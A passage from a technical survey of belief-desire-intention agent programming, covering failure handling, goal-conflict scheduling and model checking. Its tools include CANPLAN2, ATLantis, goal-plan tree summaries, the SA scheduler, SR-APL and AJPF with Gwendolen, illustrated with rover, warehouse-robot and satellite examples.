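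Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, proposed that an agent should track this reliability itself. An action whose effects differ from the expected ones would move from "functional" to "suspect" and, after repeated failures, to "deprecated". Their example is a Mars rover that drives between waypoints. A drive fails if it exceeds a time or energy limit, and the rover repeats it if the failure looks isolated. Otherwise the rover looks for another route or learns a new description of the action, after which its plans may need to be verified again. The design had not been implemented, and it assumes that all reports reaching the system are correct.

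### Blocked sub-goals and looking ahead

CAN's persistence causes another problem with sub-goals, which an agent has only to achieve another goal. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, describe an agent that wants to quench its thirst and sets out to buy a can of soda. The shop has run out of soda but has bottled water. The agent should give up on soda and buy water. However, an AgentSpeak agent may drop the whole goal of quenching its thirst because its plan is stuck, while a CAN agent may wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda.

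Their language, CANPLAN2, changes how the interpreter handles stuck plans. When the plan for buying soda cannot continue, the interpreter restores the original set of plans for that sub-goal, much as in CAN. If none of them applies, it treats the sub-goal as blocked and looks for another plan, here buying water, for the goal above it. It abandons a stuck plan only if it can act on an alternative at once. Otherwise it waits. The developer no longer has to anticipate empty shelves when writing the failure condition for buying soda.

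Versions of CAN differ on when an agent drops an intention that cannot take a step. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) gives a rule under which the agent drops any such intention, so a temporary obstacle could end a delivery. CANPLAN2 applies the rule only to intentions without an active declarative goal.

Sardina and Padgham prove that if a CANPLAN2 agent starts with no declarative goals whose success or failure conditions it believes to be true, it will have no such goals at the end of any later cycle, whatever happens in its environment. CAN lacked this property, so its agents could keep pursuing a goal they had already achieved. But the theorem covers only the conditions as written, so it would not help the hungry cat. An agent can also retry forever if some plan always applies but never works, as when a gripper closes without holding anything.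 Sardina and Padgham acknowledge this, and their mechanism depends on there being good reason to expect a plan to succeed whenever its context is true.

CANPLAN2 can also detect some unachievable goals without a written condition. The construct `Plan(P)`, from an earlier version of the language, makes the agent search through the ways of carrying out P before it acts. The search uses the agent's plan library and descriptions of what each action requires and changes. CANPLAN2 adds a rule that makes `Plan(P)` fail if the search finds no way to complete P. Suppose a robot at the shelf has enough charge to travel 30 metres, the bay is 20 metres away, and the charger is another 15 metres beyond the bay. If the robot searches first, it finds out before leaving the shelf, rather than at the bay or later, that it cannot deliver the parcel and still reach the charger.

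The answer depends on the search, which considers only methods in the plan library and assumes that only the agent's own actions change the world. Before allowing each step, the interpreter checks that it can still find a way to complete the rest, so it can react to outside changes once the agent registers them. In *A BDI agent programming language with failure handling, declarative goals, and planning*, Sardiña and Padgham (2011) combined the three features named in the title because they considered it a natural next step for these languages to make decisions beyond choosing plans one at a time.

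### Searching every execution of a CAN program

Developers can also look for badly written conditions before the agent runs. *CAN-verify* (Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues) presents a tool for this that does not require familiarity with verification techniques. The tool finds syntax errors before execution, runs CAN programs, and explores all their possible executions to check them against general requirements for agents. A journal article, *CAN-Verify* (Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani, 2025), describes the same three functions. According to *CAN-Verify Artifacts* (2023), the tool translates the program into bigraphs, which are mathematical structures of nested and linked nodes. BigraphER executes the bigraph model, and the model checker PRISM analyses the result.

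The cat program illustrates what each kind of check can find. Its failure conditions are well formed, so a syntax check would report no errors in them. A search of all executions would find the endless loop, in which the outer goal neither succeeds nor fails. The overly broad condition is harder to find. In a model that contains only the cat's beliefs, the inner goal would fail exactly as the program prescribes, so the mistake would show up only if the model also represented food that the cat has not yet seen.

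The loop appears only if the model includes the rule that restarts failed plans. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2022) note in *Modelling and verifying BDI agents with bigraphs* that some earlier approaches encoded simplified languages without features such as failure recovery. In such a model the cat's goal would fail, and the developer would never see the loop.

A search may also cover too few environments. Archibald, Calder and colleagues point out in *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* that most verification approaches analyse an agent in only some of its possible environments, although it is hard to predict exactly when outside changes will occur. They argue that safety requires assessing the agent in all circumstances, so they define environments in their model. For the cat, such a model would need to let food appear or vanish at any point during a plan.

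Two further studies add probabilities, which help to distinguish hopeless retries from worthwhile ones. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, by Archibald, Calder and colleagues, turns CAN's semantics into a Markov decision process, which is like a Markov chain except that the agent chooses among actions, each with its own probabilities. The model yields the probability of completing a mission and the strategy that maximises it. If even the best strategy has probability zero, the goal is unachievable in the model. *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty*, by Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu (2025), adds uncertain beliefs, such as those from noisy sensors, so the calculation can also account for uncertainty about the current state.

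### Goals that another agent can prevent

In a shared warehouse, a robot's success may depend on what another robot does. EF s is true even if the robot can reach s only when the other robot makes way. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express a stronger condition. Its formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F s means that the group of agents A has a strategy that eventually brings about s, whatever the other agents do. This is equivalent to EF s if A contains every agent and to AF s if A is empty.

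ATL formulas describe games in which all agents act simultaneously and their combined actions determine the next state. Suppose robot 1 is at the shelf with a parcel and can take the left or the right aisle, while robot 2 enters one of the aisles at the same time. If both choose the same aisle, robot 1 has to return to the shelf. Otherwise, robot 1 reaches a junction, and nothing can then stop it from driving on to the bay.

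| State | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | left | left | shelf |
| Shelf | left | right | junction |
| Shelf | right | left | junction |
| Shelf | right | right | shelf |
| Junction | go | left or right | bay |
| Junction | wait | left or right | junction |

A model checker finds the states from which robot 1 alone can force a delivery by working backwards from the bay. It starts with a set containing only the bay and repeatedly adds any state where robot 1 has an action that leads into the set whatever robot 2 does. It adds the junction, because "go" leads from there to the bay in either case. It can't add the shelf, because robot 2 can block whichever aisle robot 1 chooses. The set then stops growing, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F bay is true at the junction and false at the shelf.

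For both robots as a group, the model checker needs to find only one pair of actions that leads into the set. Left and right is such a pair, so the model checker adds the shelf to the set. The robots can therefore guarantee the delivery if they coordinate, though robot 1 cannot guarantee it alone.

The failure of ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F bay should not be a condition for giving up, because robot 1 could choose its move by tossing a coin at every attempt. If robot 2 cannot see the result before choosing its own move, each attempt succeeds with probability one half. As with the technician who replaces flat batteries, the delivery then happens with probability 1, even if robot 2 tries to prevent it. Under ATL, robot 1 still cannot force the goal, because an endless run of failed attempts remains possible. The failure of ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F bay is therefore a good reason to ask robot 2 for cooperation, but only the failure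 of EF bay would show that the delivery is impossible.

### Plans from strategies

*Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) uses such strategies to write an agent's plans automatically. The developer supplies a model of the environment and the agents, and goals in ATL. The tool ATLantis passes these to the model checker MCMAS and turns the strategies MCMAS finds into AgentSpeak plans.

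The test case is Goldseeker, a game played on a grid of four rows and three columns with obstacles. Two cooperating agents start at random positions and must mine a treasure together. Each may mine only once, so the ATL goal requires a strategy that brings both to the treasure before either has mined, so that they can take it in the next step. Each agent sees only its own row and column, up to the nearest obstacle, and has to infer the rest.

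ATLantis prepares a plan for every state of knowledge an agent might be in. The agent's knowledge of a row can be any non-empty subset of four values, which gives 15 possibilities, and its knowledge of a column any non-empty subset of three, which gives 7. Covering the positions of two agents therefore requires 15 × 7 × 15 × 7, or 11,025, plans for one agent. The tool generated the results for the game in just under five minutes. Adding one row and one column would increase the number of plans to 216,225, and Léveillé has not tested the tool on larger systems.

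When an agent's beliefs change, it drops all its intentions, selects the plan that matches its new beliefs and performs the first action. In the run that Léveillé describes, one agent works out its position at once from a nearby obstacle, and the other does so after one move. On the fourth turn, the first agent follows its plan and tries to move right, but it is at the edge of the grid, so it stays where it is. The strategy is still valid because it reaches the treasure later. But an agent that keeps replacing its plan after the first step could in principle keep making such detours, because the guarantee for each strategy holds only if the agent carries it through. In this run, the agents eventually mined the treasure.

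Incomplete knowledge weakens the guarantee further. Léveillé gives the example of an agent that wants a statement p to be false in the next state but cannot see whether p is true now. Action b works if p is true, and action a works if p is false. Léveillé counts the goal as achievable because some action works in each case, although the agent cannot tell which one it needs. Similarly, when MCMAS finds no strategy for a range of possible positions, ATLantis looks for a plan that works for one particular position in the range. That plan may fail if the agent is somewhere else. If there is no such plan either, ATLantis treats the goal as unachievable given what the agent knows.

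The plans also depend on a model of the other agents. ATL assumes that the members of a group cooperate fully and that all agents outside it may work against them. MCMAS can represent uncertainty for only one agent at a time, so ATLantis assumes that all the others know the complete state. This is false in Goldseeker, where both agents start out unsure of their positions. Each therefore follows plans made for a partner that knows the complete state. Léveillé defends the assumption as more realistic than requiring agents to tell one another what they know, since competitors would have no reason to do so. The environment must also be deterministic and the developer's model of it correct, so the plans don't cover a floor on which wheels sometimes slip.

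## Goal-plan trees: finding conflicts among one agent's own goals

A failure condition in CAN belongs to a single goal. An agent with two goals can have a good plan for each and still fail to achieve one, because carrying out one plan makes the other plan fail. A developer who examines the goals one at a time will not see this goal conflict.

The problem of conflicting goals is older than agent languages. In *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, Tate (1975) used a block-stacking task to show that the problem solvers of the time could not handle some kinds of goal interaction. Decades later, Winikoff, in *An Integrated Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, called agent platforms "surprisingly naive" about these interactions. Most platforms cannot detect that two goals interact, so an agent can pursue one goal in a way that undermines another.

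### Three kinds of conflict

Two goals may describe logically incompatible end states. For example, a planetary rover cannot be parked both at a distant rock and beside its lander at nightfall. As with the home and cinema goals in GOAL, such goals conflict only if both states must hold at the same moment, or if the agent cannot undo the first state to reach the second.

Goals may also compete for resources. *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw, Farwer and Bordini, 2008) distinguishes reusable resources from consumable ones. A communication channel is reusable because it becomes free again when a plan finishes with it, so two plans can take turns. Energy and time are consumable, so reordering two plans doesn't help if together they need more than the agent has.

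In the third kind of conflict, one plan undoes a condition that another plan still needs. *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents* (Yao and Logan, 2016) gives the example of a rover that has to run a rock experiment and upload an image. It collects and then analyses a sample for the experiment, and compresses and then transmits the image for the upload. The rover must be in the right position to collect the sample, but transmitting turns it out of that position. The image must be in the data buffer to be compressed, but the analysis overwrites the buffer.

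The rover loses the image if it completes the experiment first, and is out of position for the sample if it completes the upload first. But two plans of two steps each can interleave in six ways, and the other four orders all work, such as collect, compress, analyse, transmit. The rover can therefore achieve both goals by switching between the plans partway through.

### The tree and its summaries

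To find such conflicts, an agent needs an overview of everything it might do for each goal, which a goal-plan tree provides. The root is a goal, and its children are the alternative plans for that goal. The children of a plan are its subgoals, each with its own alternative plans. The agent chooses one plan for each goal and must achieve every subgoal of that plan. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) still describes the goal-plan tree as a standard abstraction of many BDI platforms, and distinguishes children that the agent must complete in sequence from those it may complete in any order.

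Shaw and colleagues reproduce a tree from earlier work that describes a rover's soil experiment. The single plan at the top has three subgoals: move to the site, analyse the soil and transmit the results. The first two subgoals have one plan each. The third has two, one of which includes moving closer to the lander before transmitting.

*Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) introduced a way to compare such trees without listing every route through them. According to Yao and Logan, the method attaches a summary of definite and possible effects to each goal and plan. An effect is definite if it occurs whichever plan the agent chooses, and possible if it occurs under only some of the plans. The summaries classify the conditions that plans require in the same way. One algorithm computes the summaries from the leaves upwards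 before the agent runs, and another updates them while it runs. For example, once the rover has decided to transmit from the site, moving closer to the lander is no longer a possible effect of that goal.

When the agent is about to adopt a new goal or subgoal, it compares that goal's summary with those of its current intentions. The new goal may be definitely safe, definitely in conflict, or possibly in conflict. If the agent cannot pursue the goal safely yet, it defers that intention.

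The comparison protects two kinds of condition. An in-condition must hold for as long as the agent pursues a goal or plan, such as an antenna staying aligned throughout a transmission. A preparatory effect is a condition that one step brings about for a later step. For example, if a rover drives to a site to analyse the soil there, it must not drive elsewhere before the analysis is over. The protection then ends, because nothing else depends on the rover's position.

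### Two experiments with 100 units of energy

Suppose a rover has 100 units of energy and two soil experiments to perform, one at site A and one at site B. The figures are invented, and for simplicity each drive uses the same amount of energy wherever it begins.

| Step | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the site | 20 | 15 |
| Analyse the soil | 10 | 15 |
| Either: transmit from the site | 25 | 30 |
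| Or: move closer to the lander and transmit | 15 | 12 |

The summary for transmitting from site A is a range of 15 to 25 units. Adding the drive and the analysis gives 45 to 55 units for the whole experiment. The range for site B is 42 to 60 units. Together, the experiments need at least 87 and at most 115 units. With 115 units the rover could choose its plans freely, and with fewer than 87 it could not complete both. With 100, the result depends on its choices:

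| | B: transmit from the site | B: move closer first |
|---|---|---|
| A: transmit from the site | 115 | 97 |
| A: move closer first | 105 | 87 |

The rover has enough resources for both experiments only if it moves closer to the lander after the one at site B. If an agent reserved the maximum each goal could require, it would turn down the second experiment unnecessarily. Reserving only the minimum would let it accept both, but it would then depend on the plans that use fewer resources being available when it needs them.

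Shaw and colleagues' agent keeps a running total of the resources required by all the goals it has committed to, and starts a new goal only if it has enough to cover the new total. Given a choice of plans, it prefers the one with the lowest requirements, so here it would use 87 units. When there are several kinds of resource, it adds up each plan's requirements into a single number. A plan could therefore have a low total while using up the scarcest resource, so Shaw and colleagues suggest weighting the resources.

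The order of the steps matters too. Suppose the rover drives to site A and then, because its interpreter alternates between intentions, drives on to site B before analysing anything. The rover must be at A to do the analysis there. It can return after analysing the soil at B, but the second drive to A uses another 20 units of energy. Even with the plans that use the least energy, it now needs 107 units, which is more than it has. The summaries can prevent this. Every plan for the experiment at B involves leaving A, which makes "not at A" a definite effect, so the agent defers the drive to B until it has finished the analysis at A.

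### How hard the problem is, and what checking gains

The agent uses summaries as a shortcut because examining every possible schedule can take too long. Three plans of five steps each can interleave in 756,756 ways, even before the agent considers alternative plans. Shaw and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some schedule achieves all the top-level goals without violating a condition or running out of resources. An agent can check a proposed schedule quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

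The proof turns logic puzzles into goal-plan trees. For example, the formula "(a or b or c) and (not-a or not-b or c)" becomes a plan with two subgoals, one for each bracket, and each subgoal has three plans, one for each term. The plans for a and not-a both need the only unit of a resource, so the agent cannot use both. One execution of the plan for c can serve both subgoals. Any schedule that achieves both subgoals corresponds to a way of making the formula true, so a fast method for scheduling any goal-plan tree would also solve any such puzzle quickly.

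In practice, many cases are easier. Shaw and colleagues gave a reasoning agent 30 goals that drew on five consumable resources and compared it with a dummy agent that started every goal at once. They repeated each set-up 50 times, following the design of Thangarajah's earlier experiments to make the results comparable. The reasoning agent started only the goals it had enough resources to complete, and it finished all of them. When resources were low or medium, it achieved 36 to 96 per cent more goals than the dummy agent, which wasted resources on goals it could not complete. The two agents took about the same time.

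A further experiment with 20 goals added interference between plans, as well as steps that could serve several goals at once. The dummy agent now missed goals even when resources were plentiful and some were left unused. Medium resources would normally not have been enough for all the goals, but the reasoning agent achieved every one because shared steps reduced the number of plans it had to execute.

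A dummy agent that starts everything is easy to outperform, and each action in these tests was just an artificial delay of 50 milliseconds. Shaw and colleagues also built their models by hand as Petri nets, which are diagrams of places, transitions and the tokens that move between them. The experiments do show that checking before committing can add little overhead compared with the failures it prevents. They also show that when resources are short, such an agent avoids failure by declining some goals, which is sensible but means it doesn't achieve all of them.

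### Choosing the next step by simulation

Thangarajah and colleagues' method treats each plan as a unit and switches to another intention only when a plan reaches a subgoal, so it cannot solve Yao and Logan's example of the rock sample and the image, in which the rover has to switch intentions between individual actions. Yao and Logan's scheduler, SA, can solve it. At each turn, SA chooses which intention to advance and, if the next step is a subgoal, which plan to use for it.

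SA uses Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates choices by playing them out at random. Each branch of the search tree is a possible next step of some intention. SA picks a promising node, adds the steps that could follow, and selects one of them. It then simulates random executable steps from that node until all goals are achieved or nothing more can run. The node's score is the largest number of goals achieved in any of these simulations. SA passes the score back towards the root to guide which nodes it explores next. In the experiments, it repeated this cycle 100 times per decision, with ten simulations per cycle, and then took the step with the best score. If several steps led to the same number of goals, it chose the one that made the goals' completion times most equal.

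Yao and Logan compared SA with three other schedulers. First in, first out completes one intention before starting the next. Round robin, the default in Jason, advances each intention in turn. The third uses summary information. For each test, they randomly generated 50 sets of ten goal-plan trees whose actions changed 20 shared facts about the world. They made sure that every goal was achievable if nothing else changed the world, so any failure came from a goal conflict. The table gives the average number of goals achieved out of ten.

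| Test | First in, first out | Round robin | Summary information | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans for every goal | 10 | 2.82 | 9.72 | 10 |
| Three in four goals with a single plan | 7.36 | 2.12 | 8.52 | 10 |
| The same, with longer plans | 6.52 | 1.32 | 8.30 | 10 |
| Ten requests to a lift | 10 | 1.10 | 10 | 10 |

An average of ten means SA achieved every goal in all 50 sets. A conflict-free schedule therefore existed each time, and the other methods missed goals the agent could have achieved. Round robin did worst because it leaves long gaps between a step and the later step that depends on it, and steps from other intentions run in those gaps. First in, first out avoids this problem but can destroy what a later goal needs before work on that goal begins. It also makes some goals wait far longer than others. In the first test, the variance in completion times was 1,856, compared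 with 19 for SA.

These conflicts arise from the agent's own choices, so better scheduling can remove them. If a simulation reaches all the goals, the agent can achieve them by following the same schedule, as long as the actions work as described and nothing else intervenes. A workable schedule may still exist even if no simulation reaches all the goals, because the search examines only a sample of the schedules.

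In a second series of tests, facts also changed at random while the agent was working. SA then gave priority to the intentions that these changes were most likely to block. With about two changes per decision, it achieved 9.08 goals on average. The best competing method, which also favours vulnerable intentions but switches only between whole plans, achieved 8.56. First-in, first-out scheduling achieved 3.28, and round robin only one. With longer plans, SA's average fell to 8.72. The best scheduler tested therefore still missed about one goal in ten when the environment changed at random.

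Yao and Logan describe the computation SA needs in these scenarios as modest, and the agent needs a new search only when the environment changes or a new goal arrives. In *Intention Progression using Quantitative Summary Information*, Yao, Alechina and colleagues (2021) nevertheless aimed to reduce this computation, because random simulation produces many obviously bad schedules. They also explain that the original summaries do not scale. The more ways an agent has to achieve a goal, the fewer effects are definite, until nearly all are merely possible and the agent learns little from comparing summaries. The summaries also grow exponentially with the size of the program.

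Their alternative estimates how likely a clash is, rather than only whether one is possible. A condition is fragile from the step that establishes it to the last step that uses it. In the rover example, the experiment at site A has a three-step route (drive, analyse, transmit) and a four-step route (drive, analyse, move closer, transmit). "At A" is fragile during the first two steps of each route, so its fragile ratio is 4 steps out of 7. The establishing ratio is the share of a goal's steps that make a given condition true. The experiment at site B also has a three-step and a four-step route. The drive makes "not at A" true once on each, so the establishing ratio is 2 out of 7. The higher these two ratios are, the more likely it is that a step for B will spoil the work at A.

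Yao and colleagues proved that computing the exact ratios is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle like the one above. They therefore estimate the ratios from randomly generated routes before the agent runs, and use the estimates to steer the search. Their results suggest that this can significantly reduce the number of simulations needed at run time.

The same kind of search can also find helpful interactions between plans, and *Robust execution of belief-desire-intention-based agent programs* proposes a scheduler that looks for these as well as harmful ones. *Intention-Aware Multiagent Scheduling* (Dann, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2020) takes other agents' intentions into account. Comparing methods across studies is difficult. In *Progressing Intention Progression*, Logan, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith considered the research so fragmented that they called for a contest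 on goal-plan trees. More recently, many researchers have turned to machine learning. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) counts 62 works that apply it to planning in BDI agents, including systems that learn which available plan to select.

### Goals and plans that stay consistent by construction

A scheduler takes the agent's goals as given and tries to fit them together. Khan and Lespérance's *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language* instead defines SR-APL, a language whose agents are not allowed to adopt incompatible goals or plans.

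In their example, an agent has a blue, a yellow, a green and a red block on a table, and it can stack blocks but not unstack them. Its two goals are a two-block tower with green on top of any colour but yellow, and a two-block tower with blue on top of any colour but red. Green can go on blue or red, and blue on yellow or green. Of the four combinations, only green on red with blue on yellow achieves both goals. An ordinary agent language lets the agent choose each plan separately, so it may put blue on green. That makes the other goal impossible, because green is now at the bottom of a tower the agent cannot take apart.

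The programmer could prevent this by adding conditions about other goals to every plan rule, but Khan and Lespérance regard that as an excessive burden. In SR-APL, the agent adopts a plan only if it knows of at least one possible future in which it achieves all its goals and carries out all its adopted plans. Putting blue on green fails this test, because no future that includes this move also includes a green tower. Although the test requires only one successful future, Khan and Lespérance prove that every run of the blocks program ends after finitely many steps with both towers built, provided nothing outside the agent intervenes.

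The agent checks that each action leaves some way of completing its plans, possibly with extra actions, rather than planning everything in advance. Suppose it intends actions a and b, b destroys the precondition of a, and a third action r restores it. The agent may perform b first and then be unable to perform a. A repair rule then makes it search for a sequence of actions that lets its plans continue, in this case r. The rule does not require the shortest sequence, so the agent may also perform unnecessary actions.

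Priorities matter when outside events make the goals incompatible. Suppose dust on the solar panels leaves the rover with 80 units of energy instead of 100, and the experiment at site A has the higher priority. The two experiments need at least 87 units, so the rover keeps the one at site A and drops the other. If the wind cleans the panels the next morning, the rover does not automatically readopt the dropped goal. In an earlier framework, Khan and Lespérance had kept such goals in reserve and reactivated them when circumstances allowed. They left this out of SR-APL because the agent spent much effort recomputing its intentions and its behaviour was hard for the programmer to predict.

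SR-APL is a model of an ideal language, and Khan and Lespérance deliberately don't address how much computation it takes. Checking that a suitable future exists requires reasoning about infinite sequences of situations. They expect this reasoning to be decidable if the domain is finite, and mention summary information as one way to make a practical version. Such a version would presumably be faster but guarantee less.

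### When the description of an action is wrong

All these methods depend on correct descriptions of what each action requires and changes. Developers already provide these in languages such as GOAL, but in Jason writing them is additional work. SA needs only the action descriptions and derives the plan descriptions from them. The summary-based method also needs conditions for plans and goals, which gives developers more chances to make mistakes.

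If a description omits one condition, a scheduler can accept an ordering that fails. Yao and Logan's description of their rover, for example, requires nothing of the buffer when the rover transmits. Suppose that on the real rover the compressed image stays in that same buffer until transmission. Analysis would then destroy the image, so the rover must transmit before it analyses, and only two of the six interleavings work. A scheduler using the original description would still accept collect, compress, analyse, transmit, and the rover would send the wrong data. Including an unnecessary effect in the description does less damage, since it leads the agent to delay or decline a goal it could have pursued safely.

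Errors in quantities have similar effects. If soft sand makes the drive to site A use 24 units instead of 20, the combination that needed 97 units needs 101 and fails, while the combination that uses the fewest units rises to 91 and still fits. A safety margin helps with errors of this size but not with a missing effect.

Yao and Logan's experiments do not measure this risk. In the generated tests, the simulated world changed exactly as the action descriptions prescribed, apart from the random changes, so the results show how well SA schedules actions when their descriptions are correct. Khan and Lespérance likewise assume that whatever an agent knows is true. If one of their axioms about an action is wrong, an agent may adopt plans that pass the consistency check but can't succeed together.

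Sensing can limit the damage. If a rover checks its buffer after the analysis, it will detect that the compressed image is gone, and it can schedule the compression again if it has kept the original elsewhere. Without this check, it records a successful upload, drops the goal and moves on to the next experiment.

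## Gwendolen and AJPF: checking the program that will run

Schedulers such as SA work from descriptions of plans and actions. A developer can also examine the agent program itself, either by running it on test cases or by using a model checker to run it in every possible way. Testing is a weak check because even a short agent program can behave in a very large number of ways.

### How many runs a small program has

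Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, counted the paths through goal-plan trees to find out how hard BDI agents are to test. They confirmed the common intuition that it is very hard. The main cause was that an agent can try another plan after a failure, which increased the number of paths much more than they had expected.

For example, suppose the parcel robot has three plans for a delivery, each with three steps, and any step can fail. If the robot gives up when its first plan fails, there are 12 possible runs, because each plan can succeed in one way and fail in three. If it instead tries its remaining plans, in any order, after a failure, there are 237 runs, because it can succeed on the first attempt in 3 ways, on the second in 18 and on the third in 54, and it can fail altogether in 162. If the robot must make a second delivery of the same kind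 once the first succeeds, there are 45 runs without retries and 17,937 with them.

A tester can see each of the nine steps both succeed and fail in four well-chosen runs, but these runs can easily miss an error that depends on the order of events. For example, the first plan might leave the gripper closed if it fails at its last step, and the third plan might need an open gripper. The error then shows up only if the robot tries the third plan after that particular failure.

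Jensen and colleagues add that a developer may be unable to reproduce a failure, because agent programs make arbitrary choices and depend on their environment. They consider model checking the most reliable method currently available, although they do not regard it as well established for environments. They also cite Winikoff's 2010 proposal to combine testing with formal verification, on the grounds that neither provides enough assurance in practice.

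### Translating AgentSpeak for SPIN

An early approach was to translate agent programs into the input language of an existing model checker. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) did this for SPIN, which reads models written in Promela. They defined AgentSpeak(F), a restricted version of AgentSpeak, and showed how to translate its programs into Promela. They also translated the properties to be checked from a simplified logic of beliefs, desires and intentions into linear temporal logic (LTL), which SPIN accepts. An LTL formula describes a single path, and a system satisfies the formula only if all its paths do. Their case study was a simulated auction. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2004) then translated AgentSpeak into Java and checked the result with Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker for Java.

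Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2004) claimed in *Model checking rational agents* that such techniques avoid the usual gap between design and implementation, but this is only partly true. The developer no longer has to write and update a separate model by hand. However, SPIN checks the Promela translation, while the robot runs the AgentSpeak program on an interpreter that SPIN does not check. Suppose the translation always uses the first applicable plan, whereas the robot's interpreter may select any of them. The program could then pass SPIN's check even if its second plan drives the robot into a shelf.

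In *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, Bordini, Dennis and colleagues raised a more practical objection to translation. Encoding beliefs and goals in the model checker's states is complex, and developers would have to repeat at least part of that work for every agent language. Instead, they ran the agent's interpreter inside the model checker.

### Gwendolen and its interpreter

The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a collection of Java classes for building interpreters. It supplies data structures for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions, and rules for changing them, such as the rule for adding a belief. To support a new language, a developer arranges these rules into that language's reasoning cycle and adds any that are missing.

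Gwendolen began as a test case for this toolkit. Dennis and Farwer, in *Gwendolen*, wrote that they did not intend it as an actual programming language, but researchers later used it to control satellites. A Gwendolen plan has a trigger, a condition (called a guard) and a body, much like an AgentSpeak plan. These two plans come from a cruise control agent by Dennis and colleagues:

```
+!at_speed_limit [achieve] : {B can_accelerate}
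    <- perf(accelerate), wait;
+!at_speed_limit [achieve] : {~B can_accelerate}
    <- *can_accelerate;
```

The agent's goal is to drive at the speed limit. If it believes it can accelerate, it does so and waits a while. Otherwise, the asterisk suspends the intention until the agent believes it can accelerate. The label "achieve" marks a declarative goal, and "perform" marks a procedural one.

In Gwendolen, `~B` means that the agent does not believe something. A different sign means that the agent believes it is false, so a programmer can distinguish the two cases that the hungry cat's program treated as the same.

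Dennis and Farwer divide Gwendolen's reasoning cycle into six stages, and the agent takes in sensor readings and messages in the last two. If no plan applies to a goal, the interpreter keeps the goal and raises an event to signal the problem. The programmer can write a plan for that event, for example to drop the goal.

A few parts of Gwendolen exist only to help with verification. For example, the interpreter keeps a list of the actions it has carried out so that a developer can check properties that mention them.

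### How the running interpreter generates the states

JPF is a modified Java virtual machine, which is a program that executes compiled Java code. It can save the state of a running program, follow one possible continuation, and later return to try the others. An AIL interpreter is a Java program, so JPF can execute the interpreter while the interpreter executes the agent. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends JPF for this purpose.

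Suppose a developer wants to check that the parcel robot will eventually believe it has delivered the parcel. AJPF works as follows:

1. It negates the property and turns the result into an automaton, a small graph that keeps track of whether the run could still become a violation. Here, a violation is a run in which the robot never comes to believe it has delivered the parcel.
2. The interpreter carries out one full reasoning cycle for an agent. AJPF then takes the result as the next state and updates the automaton.
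3. If several things could happen next, such as different sensor readings, AJPF saves the state and follows one of them.
4. If the robot comes to believe it has delivered the parcel, no continuation can violate the property, so AJPF leaves this branch and goes back to an untried option.
5. If the run returns to an earlier state without that belief having appeared, the robot could repeat the loop forever. AJPF then reports a violation. It does the same if the program ends without the belief.

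The property holds if AJPF runs out of options without finding a violation. This requires the number of different states to be finite.

AJPF saves much work by recording states only at the end of each reasoning cycle. Bordini and colleagues tested this on an agent that has to pick up an object. Plain JPF visited 11,080 states and took 7 minutes and 3 seconds to show that the agent achieves its goal, while AJPF visited 11 states and took 4 seconds. However, AJPF does not detect what happens within a cycle. If a robot adds its new position before deleting the old one, it may briefly believe it is in two places, and AJPF will miss this if both changes occur in the same cycle. Bordini and colleagues leave users to choose properties that do not depend on such intermediate changes.

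The developer gives AJPF the original agent program, with no translation into Promela. How much this achieves depends on the language. Gwendolen runs on its AIL interpreter anyway, so AJPF examines the program together with the interpreter that will execute it. Bordini and colleagues also built an AIL interpreter for GOAL, which already had its own. If a robot uses GOAL's own interpreter, any difference between the two could invalidate the result, just as an error in a translation could. (A later section describes a mismatch of this kind in vGOAL.)

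In 2010, Jongmans and colleagues avoided the second interpreter by building a model checker on top of GOAL's existing interpreter. Jensen and colleagues say the design also applies to other agent languages, but Jongmans and colleagues implemented it only for GOAL.

### Properties about beliefs, goals and intentions

Ordinary model checkers for software know about variables and errors, not goals. AJPF's property language adds five operators, here applied to a robot r:

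| Operator | True if |
|---|---|
| B(r, f) | f follows from the robot's beliefs |
| G(r, f) | f is one of the robot's goals |
| I(r, f) | f is one of its goals and it has selected a plan for it |
| A(r, f) | the last action that changed the environment was the robot's action f |
| P(f) | the agent's environment, such as a simulation, makes f true |

A developer combines these operators with "always" and "eventually". For example, Dennis and colleagues checked that if a rescue robot believes somebody is trapped at a certain position, it will eventually intend to free that person or believe the person is free. The robot stops lifting rubble only when its sensors report that the area is clear, and nobody can guarantee that they ever will. The intention operator is useful here because the developer can still show that the robot intends to do the right thing.

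Like SPIN, AJPF checks that a property holds on every run, so it verifies that an agent will do something rather than that it can. To find out whether delivery is possible, a developer can have AJPF check that the robot never believes it has delivered the parcel. If delivery is possible in the model, the check fails and AJPF returns a run in which it happens.

In this language, the operators cannot be nested, so no property can refer to what one robot believes about another's beliefs. A formula also cannot range over all squares of a map, so Dennis and colleagues had to list all nine squares of a three-by-three grid to check that the rescue robot visits every one.

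### A satellite taking its place in a formation

The largest case study by Dennis and colleagues concerns satellites in low Earth orbit. Such a satellite circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to deal with many problems by itself. In the case study, a satellite must move to the middle of a line of satellites and stay there. It has thrusters along the x, y and z axes, each with two fuel lines, so the agent can switch to the second if the first breaks.

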